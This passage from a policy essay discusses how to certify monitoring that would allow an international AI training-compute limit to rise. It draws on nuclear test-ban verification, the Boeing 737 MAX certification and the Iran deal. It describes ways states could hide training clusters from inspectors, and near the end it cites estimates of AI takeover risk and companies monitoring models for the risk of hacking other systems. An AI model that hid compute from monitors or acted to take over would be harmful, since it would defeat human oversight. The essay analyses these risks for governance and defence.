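Staged violations share this weakness, though to a lesser degree, because the testers choose them and a violator may choose differently. If inspectors caught 99% of the clusters hidden in each of four ways and 50% of those hidden in a fifth, trials spread evenly over all five would show an average detection rate of about 89%. A state that learned which method worked best would face a rate of 50%. The relevant figure for a certificate is the lowest rate among the methods a state could plausibly use, so the parties would need enough trials of each method. Testers might also never think of the method a state would choose.

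Deliberate concealment can make nuclear tests much harder to monitor. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress, concluded that seismic networks could identify explosions below one kiloton if nobody tried to hide them. When the agency's experts allowed for concealment, their estimates of the lowest yield that a good network inside the Soviet Union could reliably monitor ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. They disagreed partly about how far a treaty could restrict opportunities for concealment.

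Cooperation may also make monitoring look better than it is. A trial on a state's territory probably needs that government's consent, and officials who know about it may tell the monitors, who will then look harder than usual. Testers could spread trials over a long period at random intervals, but that would delay the certificate further. The testers, the monitors and the host government may also have reasons to want a particular result.

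Real violations would be better evidence than staged ones, but inspectors cannot randomly sample sites they have not found, and the cases that come to light are probably the easiest to detect. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and inspectors could do something similar. If one method found 20 hidden sites, another found 15, and 10 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, and five would still be missing. This works only if the methods miss sites independently of each other. A carefully hidden site is likely to escape both, which would make the estimate too low.

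### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

Measuring what happens at a known site is easier, but the United States and the Soviet Union still argued about it for years. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. According to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, explosions of that size were easy to detect and to distinguish from earthquakes, but estimating their yield was "remarkably contentious".

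The negotiators expected some errors. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could demand consultations. Both countries took many years to ratify the treaty, but in 1976 each announced it would observe the limit.

Seismologists inferred a nuclear test's yield from the strength of its seismic waves, using a formula calibrated for the American test site in Nevada. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that analysts who did not correct for this difference would greatly overestimate the yields of Soviet tests.

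The Carter administration introduced a correction to estimates of Soviet test yields in 1977. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the correction made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons appear to comply. But Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that Americans who ignored the geological differences had wrongly accused the Soviets of cheating. The same year, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a likely violation.

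The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. One would expect this if both countries tested close to the limit, since about half of all explosions at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly higher.

Analysts commonly put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lay between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. A 200-kiloton test would then have had about a one in five chance of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less. The chance of three such tests all being estimated that low was under 1%, so a state could not plan on being lucky repeatedly. But the difference in geology shifted every estimate in the same direction, and averaging more measurements would not have removed that error.

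The treaty's original protocol might have helped, because it required each side to supply geological data and details of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area. But the protocol would take effect only when the treaty was ratified, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The protocol also gave neither side an independent way to check the yields the other reported.

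The Reagan administration preferred to measure on site, using a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes and shorts the cable. They calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave, to within a factor of about 1.3. In December 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to try such measurements at each other's test sites. An FAS chronology dates the American part of this Joint Verification Experiment to 17 August 1988 and the Soviet part to 14 September, with scientists from both countries present each time.

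Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion from seismic waves alone. They obtained 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements, and concluded that the result supported earlier findings about Soviet compliance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says the success of the experiments led to ratification. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed. Its new protocol allowed on-site yield measurement for tests planned above 50 kilotons and inspection for those above 35.

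Governments could run a similar experiment on AI training. Each side would train a model at a declared site, using an amount of compute that both had agreed on and could check, while the other estimated the FLOP with its own instruments. Any consistent error would show up as a gap between the estimate and the known total. The treaty's history suggests running the experiment before anyone has to vote on a certificate, so that doubts about monitoring do not prevent governments from collecting the data that could settle them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the 1988 experiment as a precedent for cooperation between rivals. However, that experiment tested only measurement at declared sites, so it could not show whether either country would find an explosion that the other had concealed.

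### Certified stations and real explosions

The comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations that listen for underground, underwater and atmospheric explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The treaty's preparatory organisation certifies each station once it meets technical standards for its equipment, the quality and security of its data, and its link to the data centre in Vienna. Similarly, the IAEA validates an instrument by confirming that it meets its design, then authorises it for use. This process includes looking for security weaknesses.

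Such checks show that a component works, but not how likely the whole network is to catch a violation, so a certificate for AI monitoring could not rest only on tested chips, sensors or inspectors. The test-ban network has also detected real explosions. In 2006, when it was still incomplete, it recorded North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield below one kiloton, and a station in Canada later picked up traces of radioactive xenon. It detected all five of North Korea's later tests, up to 2017.

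Detecting all six North Korean tests would demonstrate only that the detection probability is at least 61%, with 95% confidence. North Korea also announced its tests, so they did not show whether the network could detect a concealed one. Confidence in the network comes more from the many earthquakes that seismologists record each year, which show how well seismic waves travel through different regions. In *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion*, analysts calculated that more than half the energy of each of the last two tests had the pattern of a source pushing outwards in all directions, as an explosion does. Radioactive gas gave less precise evidence. In *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions*, the measurement errors on gas detected in Russia were large enough to fit any yield from 1 to 10 kilotons.

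Earthquakes test the seismic networks that monitor for nuclear explosions, but nothing comparable tests the search for hidden data centres. Declared data centres are the nearest substitute, which is another reason to practise on the sites in the register.

### How certain the certifier should be

Whether monitoring is adequate is partly a political question. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that nobody can call a treaty verifiable without judging what level of risk is acceptable and which violations would matter. The parties can make that judgment explicit by comparing the harm from certifying inadequate monitoring with the harm from refusing to certify adequate monitoring.

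Let p be the probability that monitoring meets the standard in the certificate. L1 is the cost of certifying monitoring that falls short, and L2 the cost of refusing to certify monitoring that is good enough. Certifying has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L1, and refusing has an expected cost of p × L2. Certifying is therefore the better choice when

p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

A wrong certificate could let a secret project use a more capable lawful model to develop a dangerous one. A wrong refusal delays useful AI systems and might weaken support for the agreement. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the parties should certify when the probability that monitoring has improved exceeds 50%. If a wrong certificate is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 95%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%. People who expect superhuman AI to cause extinction, as MIRI does, would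 consider a wrong certificate so much worse that hardly any realistic evidence would satisfy them.

A 95% confidence level from blind trials does not mean there is a 95% probability that monitoring is adequate. Someone who began with no opinion about the inspectors, treating every detection rate as equally likely, would assign about a 95% probability to the higher standard after 59 successes in 59 trials, just enough to meet a 95% bar. But if that person also saw a one-in-five chance that a state could hide a cluster in some way the trials had not covered, the probability would fall to about 76%. Certifying would then make sense only if a wrong certificate did no more than about three times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Running more of the same trials could not raise the probability above 80%, so the parties would have to reduce the chance of an unknown hiding method, for instance by paying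 independent experts to look for weaknesses.

Under this rule, technical staff can estimate p and publish the evidence and their disagreements, while governments choose L1 and L2. If governments choose different values for them and each has a veto, the most cautious government sets the threshold.

### Who could issue the certificate

An international body would be the natural choice to certify monitoring if one existed. The IAEA has its own inspectors, laboratories and procedures for approving equipment, and its staff decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion about a state. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that could play a similar role. Smaller states would have more reason to trust its certificate than one from the United States and China alone. But it would need a testing office separate from its monitoring staff, and recruiting specialists whom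 both powers accept would take time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that finding an auditor everyone trusts can be hard, and sees this as an argument for monitoring built into hardware. Its experts disagree about whether such monitoring could work between states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible.

National agencies already have legal authority at home, and some have technical staff. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several ministries and agencies share oversight, some of them lack technical capacity, and many of the best-qualified experts work at institutes that cannot compel companies to grant access.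 Larger budgets might fix the shortage of skills, but neither government would raise its rival's training limit just because the rival's own agency had declared the monitoring adequate. National agencies are better suited to certifying a domestic rule, or to collecting evidence for others to check.

A joint team from the United States and China could design the trials together, with each side staging violations for the other's analysts to find. Each would have a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's territory, and neither would have to accept a result it had not helped to produce. The 1988 experiment worked similarly. Argentina and Brazil have gone further, with a bilateral agency that carries out mutual inspections of their nuclear material alongside IAEA inspections, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

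In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, examine how such cooperation might begin. They discuss how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims", which is also the first step in writing a certificate. They distinguish verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and want the two countries to develop methods that both can trust. A certifier would probably have to test each approach differently. Blind trials suit oversight by people, a technical proof needs experts who try to break it, and monitoring equipment in data centres needs both sides to examine the hardware. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with governments and companies.

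No official body is ready to certify that monitoring has improved. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 have no verification mechanism (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). A joint experiment at one declared site in each country would require less of the two governments than certification, and neither would have to accept a training limit first.

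If the two powers alone certified the improvement, other states would have to rely on a finding they could not check. An international body could observe the trials, publish the results and make its own estimate of p, even if the two governments still made the final decision. It could also run trials in countries where neither government has access, which a joint team could not do.

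## Keeping parties from misstating what monitoring can do

Whoever certifies that monitoring has improved will rely on evidence from companies, governments and inspectors, all of whom care where the training limit is set. In the nuclear test-ban talks, Americans who wanted to keep testing gained by calling the monitoring inadequate. Under a rule that raises the training limit as monitoring improves, doubts about monitoring keep the limit low, so people who want larger training runs gain by saying that monitoring works well.

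### Who gains by overstating

Developers have the most obvious motive to overstate what monitoring can do. In the earlier calculation for hidden training, the limit rose from zero to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP once inspectors could find clusters of 100 chips instead of 1,000. A developer would get the same increase by persuading the certifier that inspectors could do this, even if they couldn't. It is also well placed to persuade the certifier, because it owns the logs and employs the people who understand them.

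A government whose companies lead the field shares this motive, although their lead matters less when limits are low. According to Epoch AI, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could in principle complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in under an hour and a half. Both powers could use a higher limit immediately, and the one with more chips would gain mainly by running more large projects.

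A state that is already cheating has another reason to overstate what monitoring can do. A search that finds nothing should reassure its rivals only if inspectors had a good chance of finding a hidden cluster. If the certificate exaggerates that chance, the rivals will trust the state too much and search less carefully than they should.

Companies that sell monitoring tools earn more if certifiers believe the tools work. They may also disparage the system already in place so that buyers will replace it. The agency that runs the monitoring has reasons both to overstate and to understate what it can do. Its director will find it awkward to report that two years of work have produced nothing worth certifying, and a missed cluster may come to light only under a successor. Before a budget decision, the director might prefer to stress how much remains to be done.

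### Who gains by understating

Some parties, such as MIRI, would oppose larger runs however good the monitoring was, because they fear the models themselves. If the limit depends on monitoring alone, they can keep it low only by finding fault with the monitoring, whatever they think of it. A separate ceiling based on evidence about the models reduces the temptation to misstate what monitoring can do, since they can object to the models directly.

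A company that trained a larger model before the limit existed may want the limit to stay low so that newcomers cannot match it, and so have a reason to understate what inspectors can detect. A government that expects its rival to make better use of larger training runs has a similar reason.

Before a treaty exists, people who oppose any agreement gain by arguing that nobody could enforce it. An undated essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China favours arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat". That is a claim about motives, and better monitoring would not refute it. Once a treaty with a low training limit is in force, opponents are likely to switch to arguing that monitoring works very well, because that is the quickest way to loosen the limit. Supporters may be tempted to do the reverse, promising good monitoring before the signing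 and calling it inadequate afterwards. Negotiators could make both shifts harder by having each side record its estimate of the smallest detectable cluster, with reasons, before anyone agrees on a limit.

Overstatements are easier to expose than understatements. If inspectors claim they can find clusters of 100 chips and a cluster of 800 turns out to have been running for a year, the claim was probably wrong. If they can find clusters of 100 chips but are certified only for clusters of 1,000 or more, no incident reveals the error, and the loss is useful models that nobody trained. The United States made this kind of mistake when it was too pessimistic about telling earthquakes from nuclear explosions.

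### Reasons to improve monitoring

The rule also gives developers a good reason to make monitoring work. A company can earn permission for larger training runs by opening its sites, paying for trials and lending engineers to design better instruments. Under a fixed ban, a company that admits inspectors bears the cost and risks exposing its secrets but gets nothing in return. Companies also have a reason to report a competitor's undeclared site under the rule, because hidden compute lowers the limit for everyone.

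This incentive is weakened because the higher limit applies to all developers. A company that pays for a new detection method raises the limit for its competitors by the same amount, so each may wait for another to pay. Governments could solve that by charging all developers a fee. A harder problem is that developers benefit from the certificate whether or not the monitoring has improved. They will pay for real improvement only if it is cheaper and safer for them than influencing the certifier.

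### When a false claim pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows what makes a false claim unattractive. Let V be the gain to a party from the higher limit, F the penalty if somebody exposes the claim, and q the chance of exposure. If exposure also takes away the gain, the claim has an expected value of (1 − q) × V − q × F, so it pays when

q < V / (V + F)

The table gives the chance of exposure above which a party no longer gains from overstating a claim. V is 1 for a large increase in the limit and 0.1 for a small one.

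| Penalty (F) | Large increase (V = 1) | Small increase (V = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 17% | 2% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.5% |

With a penalty of 5, a one-in-six chance of exposure deters a party from lying about a large increase, and a 2% chance is enough for a small one. Raising the limit in small steps therefore weakens the motive to overstate, but only if somebody checks each step separately. A party that lies about ten small steps in a row, with a 2% risk each time, has an 18% chance of being exposed at least once, about the same as the chance needed to deter a lie about one large step. If one investigation covers all ten, the party will weigh the whole gain against that one risk, and the small steps add no deterrence. Small overstatements may also be harder to expose.

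Parties are most tempted to misstate the first improvement in monitoring. In the calculation for hidden training, improving detection from 100 chips to 16 raised the limit only about a sixth as much as improving it from 1,000 to 100. If V is 1 for the larger gain and 0.16 for the smaller, a penalty of 5 puts the bar at 17% for the first and 3% for the second. Certifiers should be most suspicious of the first claim, which they must also judge with the least experience.

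Nobody knows what q, the probability of exposure, would be. Epoch AI guessed that chip smuggling has about a 25% chance of being exposed. If q were the same, the penalty would have to exceed three times the gain. At 10%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would have to exceed nine times the gain. A small sensor supplier can't face a penalty that large, because it can lose no more than the company is worth. A powerful state might suffer only embarrassment.

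A false claim about monitoring is harder to deter if it is exposed late. A developer that has already trained its larger model by then may keep the gain, V, and lose only the penalty, F. It then benefits on average from the false claim whenever the probability of exposure, q, is below V/F. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain exposure will not deter it.

The model also assumes that there is a lie to expose. But much of what a certifier needs is judgment, for instance about which hiding methods a state could plausibly use. An expert who chooses the convenient answer to such a question has not lied, so q is close to zero whatever the penalty. The certification of an airliner shows how far a series of convenient judgments can go.

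### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's 737 airliner. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that pushed the nose down when its input indicated that the aircraft's angle to the airflow was too steep, and the pilots could not recover.

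The most detailed official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, so its conclusions about blame come from one party, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and some two dozen official interviews. They found that Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, control costs and keep to schedule, and that programme managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

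The FAA authorised certain Boeing employees to confirm on its behalf that designs met its requirements. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of those who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The committee's staff documented four cases in which these representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a condition the pilot found "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of evidence about the slow response, but the staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to a "greater certification and training impact". One representative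 agreed to the plan, and again the staff found no evidence that the FAA heard about it. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes, but did not tell the FAA.

The software also changed during certification. In March 2016 Boeing executives approved a version with more power over the aircraft at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

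Independent staff did not prevent this, because some of the pressure came from within the FAA. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers overruled the agency's experts at Boeing's request on several design questions, including lightning protection on another aircraft. In a draft internal survey, 49% of the FAA employees who responded believed nobody would address safety concerns, and 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report them.

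Few of these steps required an outright lie. The committee's staff acknowledged that not every case broke FAA rules and that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with regulations. A certificate for AI monitoring could go wrong in the same way if its supporters called a new sensor a minor update to avoid more trials, or if engineers changed a system after its trials ended. The comparison is imperfect because the FAA was certifying Boeing's own product, whereas AI developers would be trying to influence a judgment about inspectors. But crashes revealed the mistake in the 737 MAX within two years, while an overstated claim about monitoring might go unnoticed until a hidden project had succeeded.

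### The White House accord

Companies choose their own auditors under the main American agreement on AI safety, a one-page accord that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the National Law Review, the accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company must monitor its models during training and use, including for the risk that they will hack into other systems. An internal team must check whether those controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator must check them again. An independent committee of the company's board must receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

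Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. The signatories set no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and no testing methods. The government does not select or approve the auditors, and the companies need not publish the results. The National Law Review points out that a company that hires and pays its own evaluator can still get a useful review, but that the system's credibility will depend on safeguards the signatories have not written. The signatories did accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later, which leaves room to add such safeguards.

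On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced that the companies would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, but they give companies only four weeks to choose an auditor, with no standard of independence to apply.

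The accord does not limit training compute, so a weak audit under it would not raise a training limit. Weak audits would become a serious problem if governments later asked the same auditors to certify how companies use their compute. In the model above, a company that overstated its monitoring would face no legal penalty, so only damage to its reputation could deter it.

### Secrets and demands for more proof

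Better monitoring does not necessarily settle arguments about whether it is good enough. In *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks in August, Daley (2026) describes a cycle that starts because evidence of compliance can also expose secrets. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can collect, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement, and whose consent it needs, use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspections, which revive the fear of spying.

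Better technology can speed up the cycle. The AI tools that help inspectors recognise a forbidden training run can also combine harmless compliance records with power data, satellite images and job advertisements to work out how a company schedules its research.

Daley supports the political part of the argument with the dispute over muffling nuclear tests in underground cavities. The effect was real, but how useful it would be to a violator depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a violator would leave. Opponents of a test ban could stress the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and insist that any remaining chance of cheating ruled out a treaty, while supporters could stress how hard muffling a test would be. The science narrowed the range of reasonable answers but did not settle which was right. He expects the same contest over AI, with some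 demands amounting to "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

The argument rests on arms control history, since nobody has yet tried such monitoring between rival states. It is persuasive about espionage, which was already an obstacle in the 1960s. The political half needs some adjustment here, because it concerns a treaty that only requires states to declare large runs. Under a rule that links the limit to monitoring, powerful companies and officials would want doubts about monitoring resolved, and they might accept more intrusion to get larger runs. That would counteract the cycle, but perhaps too strongly, if they were so eager that they declared the doubts resolved too soon.

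### Remedies and their limits

Instead of letting developers choose and pay their certifiers, governments could hire the certifiers themselves and charge the owners of declared chips a fee. The hardware for the 59 simultaneous trials described earlier would cost about $180 million. Spread over the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, that is $9 per chip, compared with about $31,000 for a single H100 in 2025. Staff and sites would add to this, but the cost is modest. Pay is only one source of influence, though. Boeing did not pay the FAA managers who sided with it. Few people understand both AI data centres and inspection, and many of them will have worked for a developer or hope to. Banning moves between developers and certifiers for some years would reduce that influence, but it would also shrink the pool of experts.

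Governments could raise q directly by offering a prize to outsiders who hide a test cluster that inspectors fail to find. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million, not counting the chips, which the challenger can reuse. If inspectors find 90% of such clusters, a challenger succeeds one time in ten and needs a prize of $10 million to break even. If inspectors find only half, $2 million is enough. Testing a claim of 99% would take a prize of about $100 million. A small prize would therefore expose bad monitoring but not a slightly overstated claim.

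The scheme needs safeguards because an inspector could agree with a challenger to miss a cluster and share the prize, and a real violator who was caught could claim to be a challenger. To prevent the second abuse, challengers would have to register each attempt in advance with somebody outside the monitoring agency. Rewards for whistleblowers would cost less and could reveal real violations, but the reward has to outweigh the likely damage to a career. The Boeing survey suggests that many employees would hesitate without strong protection against retaliation.

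Requiring a rival state's consent adds a checker with its own reasons to look for faults. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, scored arms control treaties on the strength of their verification. The highest scores went to START I, New START and the INF Treaty, all nuclear weapons agreements between Washington and Moscow. It attributes the high scores of many such agreements more to both sides' equal incentive and ability to demand strict checks than to the danger of the weapons. A rival that can refuse each certificate should make it much harder to overstate what monitoring can do.

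Certification would require access to secrets, and a state might refuse a certificate for unrelated reasons. A rival that wants to hold the leader back can always find some doubt, as Daley's cycle predicts. The treaty could require any state that refuses a certificate to name the failure it suspects and help stage a trial of it, although no one could force a great power to accept the result. Governments may also be reluctant to pay. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) predicted that states would accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a low priority, though this might change as the risks became more pressing.

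Requiring a rival's consent gives no protection if both states want larger runs, because each could accept the other's generous assumptions. The countries that bear much of the risk would then have no say. This seems quite possible at low limits, where both the United States and China have far more chips than a single lawful run needs. Smaller states would need at least the right to observe trials and publish objections.

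Before seeing any results, the parties would agree on the number of trials, the pass mark, the kinds of hidden site and the rule for extra trials, so that no one could adjust the pass mark to suit the outcome. Daley wants tests to use agreed assumptions about what a violator can do, with disclosed funding, independent replication and published margins of error. He would also require tested evidence for any new demand for access, to restrain opponents who would otherwise think up a new way a violator could evade monitoring whenever agreement came close.

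Fixed tests also go out of date, because staff will prepare only for the kinds of site on the list. If the parties can add new kinds freely, those who want to keep the limit low will add implausible ones. The parties might instead add a kind only after an independent team had shown in a trial that it worked. This would guard against both problems but cause some delay, and the tests would still omit any method known only to a state that intends to use it.

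Finally, the monitoring agency could publish every miss and every abandoned trial alongside its successes. If an agency passed a 59-trial test on its fifth attempt, readers would know about the first four. A similar duty would have brought Boeing's simulator result to the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered the case a strong argument for a disclosure requirement. Details of a miss could help violators. Daley would let a trusted panel keep the methods secret and publish its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. This works only if both sides trust the panel to describe its findings fairly.

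People who want to keep the limit low can also quote published misses. Even excellent inspectors will often miss at least one cluster in a long series of trials, and the headline will be about the miss. If the agreed test allows one or two misses, the agency can point out that both sides accepted that pass mark before the trials began.

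## Raising the limit in steps and lowering it again

Once the parties accept a certificate, they have to decide how far and how soon to raise the training limit. They also need a way to lower it again, because the larger models may prove dangerous and better algorithms make a run of any given size more dangerous every year.

### One cycle

In a hypothetical case, lawful developers have trained models with up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and independent testers have found nothing dangerous in them. A new certificate confirms that inspectors can find hidden clusters of 100 chips within 180 days and stop an overrun at a declared site of 10,000 chips within a day. With the earlier danger level of 10²⁶ FLOP, a safety factor of 10 and an exponent of 1, the three conditions on monitoring allow a limit of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

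The parties wait a month so that any of them can challenge the certificate and technical staff can repeat the calculation. They then raise the limit to 3 × 10²⁴, at first only for two or three approved runs. A cluster of 10,000 chips completes such a run in three and a half days, but testers may need two or three months to learn what the models can do. Until then, the developers keep the models at declared sites. If the testers find nothing alarming, other developers may train up to the new limit. The permission expires six months after the certificate, and the parties renew it, change it or go back to the old limit.

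The increase is much smaller than the certificate seems to allow because the danger level keeps falling. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the budget for one model shrinks from 10²⁵ to 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. By then the same monitoring supports a limit of only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The parties therefore have to calculate the limit for the last day of the period.

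Even staying at the new limit is difficult. If monitoring doesn't improve for another six months, the conditions will support a limit of only 1.8 × 10²⁴, lower than the one before the increase. To keep the limit at 3 × 10²⁴, inspectors would have to find clusters of about 21 chips and stop an overrun within nine hours. Much of the work on monitoring would go into keeping the limit from falling.

### The size of a step and the length of the wait

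The parties can take a step safely only if testers would notice warning signs before a model became dangerous. Suppose testers would notice them in any model trained with at least a third of the danger level. If they see none in the current models, the danger level must be more than three times as high as the compute those models used. The next models can then use up to three times as much, less whatever algorithms gain in the meantime:

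largest step = w / g^T

Here w is the warning margin (3 in this case), g is the factor by which algorithms improve each year, and T is the number of years from the last tests to the end of the new permission.

| Algorithmic progress per year | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

If the result is below 1, the parties have to lower the limit. Raising the limit from 2 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ multiplies it by 1.5, which is acceptable over six months if algorithms improve threefold a year but not if they improve tenfold.

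A longer wait gives testers more time to work and inspectors more time to discover hidden projects that have exploited the larger models, which in this case takes up to 180 days. But each month uses up part of the warning margin. Pilot runs ease this conflict, because a clean result in the third month gives the parties some evidence about models of the new size and restarts the countdown on the margin. The weak point is that nobody has measured the warning margin, and it may differ for each dangerous ability.

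Raising the limit in small steps reduces the chance of crossing the danger level only if testers check models between steps. Suppose the expert panel's estimate of the danger level follows the bell curve used earlier, centred on 10²⁶ FLOP with a standard deviation of one power of ten. Given that models at 2 × 10²⁴ have proved safe, the chance that a step to 3 × 10²⁴ crosses the danger level is about 2%, and for a step to 2 × 10²⁵ it is about 21%. Parties who reached 2 × 10²⁵ in many small steps would face the same 21% in total, unless testers caught the danger on the way. Even without tests, small steps limit how far the first dangerous model exceeds the danger level, and they weaken the motive to overstate what monitoring can do.

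### The Iran nuclear deal

The nearest precedent for easing limits on a schedule is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal Iran made in July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. American negotiators designed its limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated this at two to three months and wanted at least a year, so that other governments could notice and respond. Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium.

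A one-year breakout time would be extremely strict for AI. A violator needs about 81,000 chip-days to go from a lawful limit of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, so no declared cluster could have more than about 220 chips. Governments that want larger clusters have to accept only days of warning.

The limits on enrichment were due to expire on fixed dates, whatever inspectors found. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme and some European sanctions would end after eight years, but could end earlier if the IAEA reached its broader conclusion about Iran. Because these restrictions would end in 2023 anyway, Iran could gain only a few years by giving inspectors what they needed for that conclusion. But a government in Iran's position would hardly have signed without a fixed end date, because without one its rivals could have kept finding reasons for doubt forever.

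The deal broke down before anyone could see whether the incentive worked. President Trump, who objected to the expiry dates among other things, withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. From July 2019 Iran exceeded those limits one after another, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. When the eight years ended in October 2023, the IAEA had not reached its conclusion. The UN missile restrictions expired anyway, but the European Union and Britain kept their sanctions because of Iran's violations. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites.

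The drafters had more success with snapback, the mechanism for reversing sanctions relief. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council of serious non-performance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, and Iran declared that a recent agreement with inspectors no longer applied.

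This history suggests using dates in a training limit only to end permissions, never to grant them. A drafter who has to offer a date for granting permission could require both the date and the certificate, so that the passing of the date is not enough.

### The AI Futures Project's plans

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a proposal for the United States alone, also starts with a blunt restriction and replaces it as supervision improves. The government would first order a temporary pause, for example by requiring AI companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. Training could resume once auditors could check how companies divide their compute. At least 70% would then go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research with published code and results, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Instead of setting these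 shares, the rules could bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training.

In the last stage, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would set a maximum. AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% existential risk per month and acknowledges that this is enormously high. Three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together reach about 42%. This is close to the project's illustration, in which hypothetical assessors put the chance of an AI takeover at about 40% under such a regime and 75% for development at full speed. AI Futures Project also warns that companies will press the assessors to call their models safe, and that a government could abuse these subjective judgments to punish a company it dislikes.

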